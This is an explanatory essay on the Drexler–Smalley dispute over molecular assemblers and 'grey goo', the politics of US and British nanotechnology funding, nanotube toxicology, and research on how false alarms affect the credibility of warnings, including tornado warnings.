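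### Fingers, enzymes and water

Smalley set out his objections in Scientific American in September 2001, writing that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He argued that to control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near the place where the bond forms, which would take several tiny fingers. The fingers would be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger would stay attached.

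Drexler answered in an open letter on the Foresight Institute's website in 2003, and Chemical & Engineering News printed it that December with three further letters. He wrote that nobody had proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms would stay attached to their neighbours and need no fingers to hold them. He had been describing this since 1981, so he had good reason to feel misrepresented. But Smalley's reading was understandable, because the arithmetic in *Engines of Creation* is in atoms per second. In 1999 Ralph Merkle, a director of the Foresight Institute, was still describing robotic arms that moved atoms, according to MIT Technology Review.

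In his first reply, Smalley apologised for any offence and said that *Engines of Creation* had started his own journey into nanotechnology. In response to Drexler's remark that assemblers, like enzymes, needed no fingers, he argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine that used them could not make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials of modern technology. He said a machine that did without water would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He overstated the point about water, since Alexander Klibanov's group at MIT had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. But it was reasonable to ask Drexler what chemistry he had in mind.

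Drexler replied that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together without liquid, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping other molecules apart. He cited calculations in his book *Nanosystems* (1992), which suggested that suitable reactions could run a million times a second, as reliably as computer switches. He also pointed out that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. Smalley answered that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work this way.

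Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about the length of that list, and experiments could have helped to settle the question. A chemist could choose one of Drexler's reactions, push the molecules together with a positioned tool and count how often the right product formed. Neither man cited a test of this kind, although Hyojune Lee and Wilson Ho had used the tip of a microscope in 1999 to bond carbon monoxide to single iron atoms. Drexler relied on theory, and Smalley on a chemist's knowledge of how often reactions go wrong. The New Atlantis wrote in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas, but the lack of a refutation did not show that they would work.

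### Who scared the children?

The dispute about public fear was separate from the one about chemistry. If Smalley was right about the chemistry, grey goo was impossible. Even if he was wrong and Drexler was right, grey goo was not necessarily likely, because an assembler fixed in place inside a factory cannot consume a forest. Drexler made this point in his second letter, where he wrote that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots".

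In his last letter, Smalley turned to the frightened schoolchildren without addressing this point. He had spoken to about 700 students, hundreds of whom had written essays beforehand, and he read the best 30. Nearly half of those assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and he found a good deal of worry about what they would do. Thirty prize essays can't show how common these views were among the students or where they got the idea. Some of them may have got it from *Prey*, which had come out the year before.

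Drexler's side thought Smalley's real motive was to protect research funding. The Foresight Institute claims that Smalley attacked Drexler's idea because Joy's essay threatened government funding. In *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004), Drexler accused the leaders of a "funding coalition" of trying to narrow the field to exclude his version of it. Smalley's own words partly support this. In a passage that Drexler quoted against him, Smalley said people should not let "this fuzzy-minded nightmare dream" scare them away from nanotechnology, and that the government's research programme should go forward. But chemists had doubted the assembler before Joy made it a political problem. Concern about funding may explain why Smalley argued so publicly, but it doesn't explain well why he didn't believe in the assembler.

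*Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) argues that both men were doing boundary work, trying to settle whose research counted as nanotechnology. In this account, Chemical & Engineering News and similar publications also recruited the two men, and reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing camps that would attract readers. Baum's introduction to the letters fits this account, because he had the two men "square off" while noting that both thought the benefits of nanotechnology were almost limitless. By then, Drexler roughly believed that assemblers might work but that grey goo was still very unlikely, and readers who had to choose between "for" and "against" would have had trouble finding that view.

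### From replicators to factories

In June 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal Nanotechnology. They argued that a manufacturer could get the benefits of exponential growth without free-roaming replicators. A desktop factory could make the parts for another factory, and production could still double each time. The factory's robot arms would stay fixed in place and need purified chemicals from outside. In its press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the Institute of Physics, which published the journal, compared an arm removed from the factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket.

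A runaway replicator would need to fit into one tiny body complete instructions for copying itself, all the necessary equipment, a way of moving about and the ability to live on whatever it found. The last is especially hard because living things differ so much in their chemistry. Phoenix and Drexler concluded that factories would be simpler and more efficient, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building anything like a runaway replicator.

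Drexler and Chris Phoenix worried more about deliberate misuse of nanotechnology factories than about accidents. Phoenix warned that someone could use the factories to make "powerful non-replicating weapons in unprecedented quantity", which might lead to an arms race or a war. He wanted policymakers to study deliberate abuse first and to treat runaway replication as a more distant issue.

This is a good answer to the laboratory accident that Drexler warned about in 1986, because a replicator that nobody has built cannot escape. It is a weaker answer to deliberate misuse, because a terrorist does not have a manufacturer's incentives. The Register's account of Joy's essay mentions his concern about evil uses of these technologies. Phoenix and Drexler could reply, probably correctly, that ordinary weapons would be much easier to make, but that makes a deliberate release less likely without ruling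 it out.

In the press release, Drexler still described runaway replicators as "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics", though nobody could build one with existing tools. A week later he repeated that no physical law forbade them.

Most of the coverage left that out. The University of Toronto Magazine reported that Drexler had "consigned" grey goo to myth and called the scenario "near-impossible". Drexler complained that the Sydney Morning Herald had him saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and then, two sentences later, warning that it could produce powerful weapons. The organisations that publicised the paper were also to blame. The Institute of Physics had put "slays" in its headline and presented the paper as an admission. Two days earlier, Drexler's own organisation, the Foresight Institute, had announced it in *Drexler calms fears of runaway replicators*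 (2004) as a way to calm an "overactive fear". A reporter in a hurry could reasonably have concluded that Drexler had withdrawn his warning entirely.

The Institute of Physics release also included a complaint about "scaremongering over remote scenarios". Six months after Smalley accused him of frightening children, Drexler was publicly associated with a similar complaint about other people. Paul Berg had made a similar shift in the 1970s, and both men had changed their emphasis more than their views.

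### Drexler's reasons

Smalley's accusation came too late to explain the shift to factories. According to Drexler, researchers had begun to drop small self-copying systems more than a decade before 2004. Freitas's paper partly supports him, because in 2000 it cited *Nanosystems* for a multi-stage manufacturing system that could make its own weight in products in about 1,000 seconds. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* records that the Foresight Institute adopted safety guidelines in 1999 and 2000. Phoenix and Treder (2003) recommended large, self-contained factories in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* in January 2003, though they revised the text that December.

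But the change was less clear-cut than Drexler remembered. In 1999 Merkle still thought self-replicating assemblers were the most likely route, and critics complained that Drexler refused to alter his original picture. The factory idea was older than the backlash, but Drexler's circle was slow to present it to the public.

The backlash probably did influence how hard Drexler pushed the new picture in 2004. He wrote that grey goo had come to dominate people's thinking about advanced nanotechnology, and that scientists who wanted to dissociate their own work from it had then issued "false scientific denials" of molecular manufacturing as a whole. If he was right, the scenario was damaging the project he cared about most, which gave him a strong reason to separate the two. His account is unusually direct testimony that the reaction to a warning changed what its author chose to stress. It is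 also convenient for him, because it makes the change look like a correction of other people's mistakes.

When people asked Drexler what he would do differently, he said he would still have described the dangers, because in 1986 he had feared that excitement about the benefits would lead people to ignore the risks. But he would have picked a duller name than "grey goo", such as "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have talked much sooner about desktop factories, so that people pictured something like a printer, a bulky box on "small rubber feet" that stayed in place.

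Describing a factory that resembled a printer would probably have helped Drexler more than choosing a different name for grey goo, because it would have given people something else to imagine. The magazine Compute! could alarm its readers with the arithmetic of replication alone, and a threat to turn the biosphere to dust within days is memorable whatever it is called.

Drexler returned to the episode in a later essay, *When Ideas Round to False*. He argues that a complicated idea is often true only under certain conditions, which people drop as they repeat it. His proposal to guide chemical reactions by limiting how molecules move became "building atom by atom", and then nanobots with fingers that stacked atoms like LEGO. Chemists rightly rejected the nanobots, and people assumed they had refuted the original proposal. Drexler thinks experts can become a true idea's most effective opponents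 this way, even though they are trying to protect the truth.

This describes the dispute about fingers fairly, but it fits grey goo less well. Drexler blames the popular press for the distortion and complains about a "mythos of swarming nanobots", without mentioning that his own book had described omnivorous artificial bacteria that spread like pollen. In 2004 he was more candid about his own part.

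### What became of his standing

Drexler lost most of his influence over nanotechnology, the field he had made famous. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011) argues that sociologists have paid too little attention to the role of popular movements in the emergence of scientific fields, and studies that role in American nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute's conferences show how such a movement can lose control of its subject. The first, in 1989, drew about 150 people, and more than half of the talks covered policy, computation, the effects on society and Drexler's assemblers. By 1998 about 300 people came, more than 120 of them from universities and government laboratories, and a Nobel laureate gave the main talk. The biochemist Reza Ghadiri was pleased that the talks now emphasised "things you can test". Many of the scientists the movement had attracted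 wanted to leave Drexler's vision behind.

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler replaced the word "nanotechnology" with "atomically precise manufacturing", according to a sympathetic review on the website Fourmilab. He still complained in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that others had "hijacked" the original term to fund research on new materials. He believes the controversy did "reputational damage that facts have not repaired". It is hard to say how much of that damage came from grey goo, because many chemists had already lost patience with him by 1999.

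Nobody has built an assembler, so it is still unclear whether his warning was right. His forecast of how people might get there has held up better. In 1981 he proposed designing proteins as the first step towards molecular machines. That proved very difficult for about forty years, until AI systems made it far easier. He now considers the path open, although he expects several more generations of materials and devices before anyone can build the factories.

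Drexler later worked on AI risk as a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and now regards nanotechnology as secondary to AI, according to *Eric Drexler*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. On the same forum, *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recommends reading his articles in full rather than relying on simplified versions. It also argues that he leaves important questions underexplored, including how a world with extremely capable AI could fail.

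## What did the fear of grey goo do to nanotechnology research?

While Drexler was losing influence over nanotechnology, the field was attracting a lot of money. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies. The initiative's official definition of nanotechnology, given in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), covers work on atoms and molecules at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Drexler's assemblers would qualify, but so does a great deal of ordinary chemistry. According to Keiper's *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (2003), one official told Congress that photography was a branch of nanotechnology.

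Drexler's supporters often say that mainstream scientists took the word "nanotechnology" from him, along with the money that came with it. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), Richard Jones, a British physicist who has advised a funding agency, finds this too simple. He points out that the engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word in 1974 for very precise machining. Most of the sciences involved were well established before anyone grouped them together, and chemists and physicists had an obvious reason to adopt the name when governments attached money to it. This explanation does not require a conspiracy, though Jones took part in these disputes and stresses that his account is a personal one.

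The initiative's leaders gained a lot from the broad definition. Hundreds of laboratories had a stake in the budget, and makers of sunscreens and stain-resistant trousers could show results quickly. The leaders also kept much of the glamour of Drexler's version of nanotechnology while funding almost none of it. In a House debate in November 2003, Representative Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", as The New Atlantis reported.

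The fear of grey goo gave mainstream researchers another reason to distance themselves from Drexler. Keiper thought they worried that his talk of dangers would make their own modest work seem hazardous or fantastical. But Smalley also had scientific doubts. In 1999, before Bill Joy's essay, he told a congressional subcommittee that Drexler's version of nanotechnology would "always remain a fantasy".

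### The study that Congress dropped

In April 2003 the House Science Committee held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. The hearing's background paper cited Joy's warning. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute described the benefits of molecular manufacturing. According to the committee, the political scientist Langdon Winner said that ignoring public concerns about research had led to distrust.

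The next month the House passed the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* by 405 votes to 19, a count recorded on an NIH page about the bill. It asked the National Academy of Sciences to find out whether molecular manufacturing was feasible and what stood in the way. If it was feasible, the academy was to estimate how long it would take and recommend a research agenda. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, which became law on 3 December, asked for something different:

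| | House bill, May 2003 | Act, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study | "Molecular manufacturing", with detailed questions | "Molecular self-assembly", with no further questions |
| Self-replicating machines and their release | Safety study within six years | Safety study in the first review, due by June 2005 |
| Spread of molecular manufacturing | Part of the safety study | Not mentioned |

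Chemists already knew that molecules could self-assemble, or arrange themselves without anyone positioning them, as soap molecules do in the skin of a bubble. An industry newsletter compared the new study to one on the feasibility of sharpening a stick with a knife, in a passage reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *TNT Weekly* (2003). Its editors had assumed that a politician had confused two similar terms, but soon heard that the change was deliberate.

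The NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, had lobbied for it. Its executive vice-president, Nathan Tinker, told the columnist Howard Lovy that the group's leaders had complained about the House's studies to the staff of Senator John McCain, whose committee was handling the Senate bill. Rawstern (2003) collected this account and comments from both sides in *Omission in the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*.

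The Senate's bill had two research centres where the House's had its studies, according to the American Institute of Physics. Internet News' *Senate Committee Approves Nanotech R&D Bill* reported that the Alliance had endorsed the Senate's version. The Alliance probably had only to persuade negotiators not to accept the House's wording, which is easier than getting senators to remove their own. Critics are therefore slightly misleading when they say, as they usually do, that the Alliance got the study deleted.

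The evidence about who lobbied is therefore good, but the evidence about why is much weaker. Tinker said the government should concentrate on technologies with a likely market within about 15 years and a "better return on investment". The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes Mark Modzelewski, the head of the Alliance, as saying that serious scientists had no interest in "playing with Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Drexler and his allies thought the real reason was fear, though they were guessing at their opponents' motives. Drexler wrote that the field's leaders wanted to distance it from "fears that might threaten funding", and the law professor Glenn Reynolds thought businesses found advanced nanotechnology too "spooky" to discuss.

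The wording of the act suggests that fear was not the main motive. Anyone trying to keep grey goo out of the news would have removed the study of self-replicating machines escaping into the environment. Congress kept that study and moved it earlier, although Tinker's group had complained about it too. Congress also told the programme to consider artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity", another subject likely to cause alarm. It dropped the one study that might have produced a new research agenda, which could then have competed for the roughly $3.7 billion the act authorised over four years. Tinker's explanation fits these choices better than Drexler's, though lobbyists may have said other things in private.

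Modzelewski accused Drexler's supporters more of madness than of fearmongering. The New Atlantis reported that in emails to Reynolds he compared their ideas to a drunk's belief that bugs were crawling under his skin. That accusation is closer to Huw Price's reputation trap than to a charge of fearmongering, and it may do more to deter research. Drexler wrote that students who wanted to work on molecular manufacturing had no sponsors, and that laboratories and start-ups working towards it had to hide their intentions. He gave no names, so his claims are hard to check.

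### The review of 2006

The National Research Council, the operating arm of the National Academies, examined molecular manufacturing anyway. Its review committee held a workshop in February 2005 and heard from sceptics and believers. According to *Assessing the Nanotech Revolution* in The New Atlantis, one reviewer said that if they did not look into the subject, "we can all go home!" The Council's final report explains that the committee chose to go beyond self-assembly and ask whether manufacturing systems could build complex products with molecular precision.

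The committee accepted that theorists could calculate how such a system might perform. But it thought nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions the system could carry out, how fast it would run or how many errors it would make. Drexler and Smalley had disagreed largely about these points, and the committee did not settle their dispute. It recommended funding experiments that could test the calculations.

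Drexler's supporters were pleased with the National Academies report, as the title of the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* suggests. The report weakened Smalley's claim that assemblers were impossible, because it treated biological systems working outside a cell as a model for future factories. But it gave just as much reason to doubt Drexler's confidence, since the committee found no experiments to support predictions of reliability.

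### From grey goo to loose particles

In Britain, campaigners played a larger part in the argument. The ETC Group, a small organisation based in Canada, had coined the word "Terminator" for sterile seeds when it was called RAFI. In January 2003 it published *The Big Down*, a report calling for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group discussed grey goo, but it also complained that companies were already selling very small particles whose effects on health hardly anyone had studied.

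This was a reasonable worry, because a material can behave differently when its particles are tiny. One reason is that chemical reactions happen at surfaces. A solid cube one centimetre wide has a surface of 6 square centimetres. The same material cut into cubes 10 nanometres wide has a surface of 600 square metres, a million times as much. A substance that toxicologists have tested in lumps may therefore need testing again as a powder.

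In April 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. Joe Kaplinsky (2003) called him "nutty as a fruit bat" in *Nanotechnology*, an article for the website spiked, and accused environmental groups of scaremongering. Kaplinsky complained that campaigners were using fantasies about nanobots to attack ordinary chemistry, and that scientists were wasting their time "researching and debating mythical risks".

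The prince replied in the Independent on Sunday in July 2004 that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He quoted a retired engineering professor who thought nanotechnology might bring upsets like thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Lancaster University's *IEP 426* describes the comparison as an attempt to encourage precaution. The prince mentioned the mocking headlines, so they very probably shaped what he wrote, but he may have been correcting the record rather than retreating.

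Meanwhile, in June 2003, within weeks of the headlines, the government announced that it had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study the subject. The timing suggests that publicity mattered, and three bioethicists quoted by Kaplinsky made the connection explicit that year. Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer called the ETC Group's demand a "wake-up call" and argued that researchers could avoid a moratorium only by attending to the ethics of nanotechnology immediately.

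The two academies published their report in July 2004. They rejected a moratorium and discussed grey goo in an annex, saying they had seen no evidence that self-replicating nanomachines were possible. But they took the ETC Group's other complaint seriously. They distinguished particles fixed inside a solid, such as a computer chip, from loose ones that people might inhale or swallow. They wanted factories and laboratories to treat loose nanoparticles as hazardous, and regulators to treat them as new chemicals even when the same substance was already sold in larger pieces. They also asked for a research centre on the subject, costing £5 million to £6 million a year.

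### What the toxicologists found

The British government declined to pay for the centre. In 2007 its advisory Council for Science and Technology found that over the previous five years the government had spent an average of only £600,000 a year on the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials.

American federal spending on environmental, health and safety research rose faster. By the initiative's own count, it went from about $38 million in 2006 (about 3 per cent of the initiative's budget) to about $90 million in 2010 (nearly 5 per cent). But when Andrew Maynard and his colleagues at a nanotechnology project in Washington examined the 2006 grants, they found only about $13 million for work that was mainly about risk.

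Some early alarms did not hold up. In 2004 Eva Oberdörster reported that buckyballs, the carbon molecules for which Smalley shared his Nobel prize, had damaged the brains of young largemouth bass. Three years later Theodore Henry and colleagues found that the harm in young zebrafish came from breakdown products of a solvent used to disperse the buckyballs.

Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, proved a more lasting worry. Some are long, thin and durable, like asbestos fibres. Asbestos is dangerous partly because the cells that clear debris from the body by swallowing it cannot swallow fibres longer than about 15 or 20 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). If the danger comes from length, long nanotubes should cause similar harm and short ones should not.

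Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues tested this prediction in a 2008 study in Nature Nanotechnology. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice, because the abdominal lining resembles the chest lining, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. Some mice received long nanotubes, and others received short or tangled ones. For comparison, other mice received long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres or fine carbon particles. The researchers measured inflammation after a day and looked for granulomas, small clumps of inflamed tissue, after a week.

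Long nanotubes and long asbestos caused both, while the other materials did little. Medical Device Daily quoted the abstract's description of the effect as "asbestos-like, length-dependent". The comparisons are convincing evidence that length matters, because if carbon or small size alone were to blame, the tangled nanotubes and carbon particles should have done similar harm. But the experiment, which Poland and colleagues called a pilot study, could not show whether workers would breathe in enough long nanotubes to be harmed, or whether the inflammation would lead to cancer.

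Later research partly answered the question about cancer. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one rigid type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify the others. In 2016 Japanese researchers reported lung tumours in rats that had inhaled that type for two years. Kaplinsky was right about the nanobots, but the scientists he thought were wasting their time found a hazard. Manufacturers can reduce it by making shorter or more tangled tubes.

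### Afraid of fear

Officials hoped that safety research would reassure people as well as protect them. In 2011, the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* still listed safety concerns and "maintenance of public confidence" among the main policy challenges.

The Dutch sociologist Arie Rip examined the thinking behind this in *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006). He used "folk theory" to mean a pattern that people in a field treat as obvious and repeat without checking. One such theory among nanotechnologists was that GM crops, a promising technology, had failed because their supporters let the public turn against them, and that nanotechnology would be next. Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Smalley's university, had told the House hearing in 2003 that public opinion could go from "wow" to "yuck". Rip called this worry "nanophobia-phobia", the fear that the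 public would be afraid. He drew on meetings and documents rather than a survey, so he showed that such talk was common among nanotechnologists but not how many of them believed it.

The public was mostly unafraid of nanotechnology. Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie telephoned 1,536 Americans for a study published in 2004, and more than 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. Forty per cent expected the benefits to exceed the risks, and 22 per cent expected the opposite, but about 60 per cent had little trust in business leaders to protect them from the risks. In a survey for the British academies' report, only 29 per cent had heard of nanotechnology. Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys in 2009 and found that people who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected more risk by about three to one.

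An accident in Germany tested public attitudes to nanotechnology more harshly than any survey. In March 2006, nearly 100 people reported breathing problems after using a bathroom sealant called Magic Nano, and several went to hospital. The ETC Group renewed its call for a moratorium. German officials found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. The public did not turn against nanotechnology, even though the can had "Nano" on it.

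The scientists' worry was still reasonable, because opinions based on almost no knowledge can change quickly. Satterfield and colleagues found that more than 40 per cent of people were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported in 2009 that when they gave Americans balanced information about nanotechnology, people split according to their existing values. Those who generally trusted markets and industry became more favourable, and those who were suspicious of them became less favourable. Information alone might therefore not have reassured a worried public.

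### A better question and a neglected one

The shift in attention from assemblers to loose particles clearly improved safety research. Loose particles existed, workers were handling them, and toxicologists could test them on mice, which was impossible with assemblers. The fear of grey goo probably helped cause this shift by drawing newspapers and then ministers to nanotechnology, which sunscreen ingredients alone might not have done. But the ETC Group had asked about particles before the headlines, and toxicologists already worried about fibres because of asbestos, so some of this research would have happened anyway.

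The change also left molecular manufacturing short of both evidence and the funding to look for it. Hughes, in *Let the Nanotech Wars Begin!*, describes a debate at which Drexler's opponents reportedly said he could not have money for experiments until he had a feasibility study, or money for a feasibility study until he had done experiments. Hughes was firmly on Drexler's side, so his account may favor Drexler. But the British academies' annex had a similar weakness, because it cited the lack of evidence for such machines when hardly anyone was paying researchers to look for it.

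The 2006 review was public and recommended experiments, which is a good reason not to say that anyone buried the question, but American officials did not build a programme around that recommendation. In 2008 a British research council gave the physicist Philip Moriarty, who had publicly disputed the case for molecular manufacturing, a grant to test some of the reactions that Drexler's allies had proposed for building with diamond. His group flipped pairs of silicon atoms between two positions using only mechanical force, which is a long way from making diamond. The grant was worth about $3 million, less than a thousandth of what Congress had authorised for nanotechnology in 2003.

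## Do false alarms and frightening messages cost people their credibility?

Nobody can yet say whether grey goo was a false alarm, because nobody has built the self-replicating machine it involves. Researchers have had longer to judge warnings about chemicals, medicines and food. One study found that about one in twenty were false alarms, and another found two in five. The figures differ mostly because the studies chose their cases differently and used different definitions of "false".

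### How many warnings are false?

The low figure comes from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which examined critics' frequent claim that precautionary regulation makes governments act against dangers that do not exist. Hansen and colleagues searched books, articles and websites for examples, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as an overreaction. They compared each case with reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization, and counted it as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected danger and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the danger was absent.

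In a later chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, listed their verdict on every case:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
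| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the 1976 swine flu scare, the fear that irradiated food would harm people, and a forecast that a maize disease would return and ruin the harvest.

Four false alarms out of 88 cases is surprisingly few, largely because the study counts a false alarm only if regulators acted on it. The MMR claim was false and led many British parents to refuse the vaccine, but it did not count because health agencies kept recommending vaccination. That definition makes sense in a study of regulators but not in a study of people who give warnings. Counting all eleven unregulated cases as false alarms would raise the total only to 15, and even that is probably too high, because the eleven include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

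Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the researchers had called many highly uncertain risks "real". For example, he said, they had treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements. If he is right, some of the 28 "real" risks may be unproven or may not exist, which could be one reason the researchers found so few false alarms. Showing that a danger is absent is also much harder than leaving the question open. Hansen and Tickner noted that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had judged only one substance probably not carcinogenic to humans. They put both GM crops and the monarch butterfly among the unsettled cases.

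The larger problem is that most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles that complained about overreaction. Such a list omits warnings that everyone accepts as true, as well as false ones that nobody complains about. The study therefore shows how many of the critics' examples passed a strict test, but provides little evidence of how often warnings are false. The list also omits recombinant DNA, which arguably meets the definition because the NIH restricted experiments that later looked harmless.

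The higher figure comes from a better list of cases. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who took 31 health controversies of 1948 to 1971 from a list that an earlier researcher published in 1977. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. Important exceptions included Rachel Carson, who wrote about the pesticide DDT as a journalist and a citizen.

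Mazur also found that warnings were no more or less likely to be valid when their sources or journalists had worked unusually hard to publicise them. With only 31 cases, he could have missed a modest difference, but the result counts against dismissing a danger because somebody has promoted it loudly.

### A good warning that usually comes to nothing

Counting false alarms can also be unfair to the person who gave the warning, because a good warning may be about something unlikely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of losing $100, and a precaution would remove the risk. The expected loss is $10, so the precaution is worth buying if it costs less than that. At $6 each, a hundred such precautions would cost $600 and prevent losses of about $1,000. Yet in about ninety of those cases nothing would have happened anyway, and somebody could accurately say that the money had achieved nothing.

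The swine flu scare shows how this works with real figures. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new flu virus, and one died. The virus was similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader's health group complained that everyone was being alarmist. But the previous flu pandemic, in 1968, had killed about 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a similar loss, a pandemic needed only about a 3.5 per cent chance of happening (135 ÷ 3,900) to justify the spending on financial grounds alone. As far as experts knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

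The virus did not come back. The vaccine seemed to cause a rare nerve disease in roughly one person in 100,000 to 200,000, and officials stopped the programme after vaccinating 40 million people. These outcomes do not show that the warning was unreasonable, but the response is easier to criticise. A member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. A few members talked about this during a break and decided that distribution would take too long, but the full committee never properly discussed it.

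A single outcome is weak evidence of whether someone is exaggerating a risk, but a long series is stronger evidence. Suppose one person correctly warns of a 10 per cent risk, and another says 10 per cent when the true risk is 1 per cent. If each gives ten warnings about independent cases, the chance that nothing happens in any of them is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, for the accurate person and 0.99¹⁰, or 90 per cent, for the exaggerator.

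| Warnings in a row with no disaster | Chance if the warner is accurate | Chance if the warner exaggerates tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |

One warning that isn't followed by a disaster is little evidence that the person exaggerated. Ten are some evidence, and thirty are strong evidence. People who claim more certainty can lose their credibility much faster. If someone says that a disaster is 90 per cent likely and it does not happen, either they were wrong about the odds or the one-in-ten outcome happened. Edward Yourdon, who called serious Y2K failures inevitable, had more to explain in January 2000 than someone who had called them possible.

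This method works only if the person giving the warning states a probability and other people can see whether the danger arrived. If precautions remove the risk, an accurate person and an exaggerator end up with identical records, which is one reason people still argue about Y2K. Most people who warn about a new technology do it once or twice in a career, so they can't build up a series of thirty.

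### Crying wolf

Weather forecasters issue the same kind of warning again and again, so researchers have used these warnings to test whether false alarms make people stop listening. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings in the years before 2015 were false alarms, meaning that no tornado followed in the warned area.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between the storms, they found that a tornado killed 12 to 29 per cent more people and injured 14 to 32 per cent more where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between areas. They counted casualties, so they could only infer that people had ignored the warnings.

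For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings and asked what people had done. For each ten percentage points higher a county's false-alarm rate was, the odds that a household had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower, and the odds that it had taken shelter were nearly 40 per cent lower.

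People hardly seemed to notice the false alarms. When asked to rate how common they were on a scale of one to ten, 65 per cent answered one or two, although more than half of the warnings in most of the counties had been false. The counties' actual rates did not predict people's answers, and those answers did not predict what people did. It is hard to see how false alarms could destroy trust if people don't remember them. Perhaps broadcasters or neighbours pass on warnings less urgently after false alarms, or the counties differed in some other way. The study covered only 17 events, and just 11 per cent of the households that the researchers tried took part, so a few unusual places could have produced the result.

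*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) did not find the same pattern in the south-eastern United States. Actual false-alarm rates did not predict whether people protected themselves, and people who thought false alarms were common were *more* likely to take shelter. The field evidence therefore supports a cry-wolf effect in some places but not as a general rule.

People may also care about why an alarm was false. When Trainor and colleagues asked people what "false alarm" meant, 41 per cent described a reasonable forecast that had not come true. Another 35 per cent described a warning given without good cause, and a few of them said forecasters lied.

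One way to reduce false alarms is to give fewer warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that American forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning", which meant fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in reducing false alarms. But his 2009 study with Sutter had found that false alarms and shorter notice did about equal harm, so forecasters could not save lives just by trading one for the other.

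LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested another remedy, telling people the odds, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. They had students play the manager of a company that salts icy roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20 per cent. A computer advised the students, and when it followed this rule exactly, 64 per cent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. As in the example of the precaution that costs 6, even the best possible advice to salt was usually followed by no freeze.

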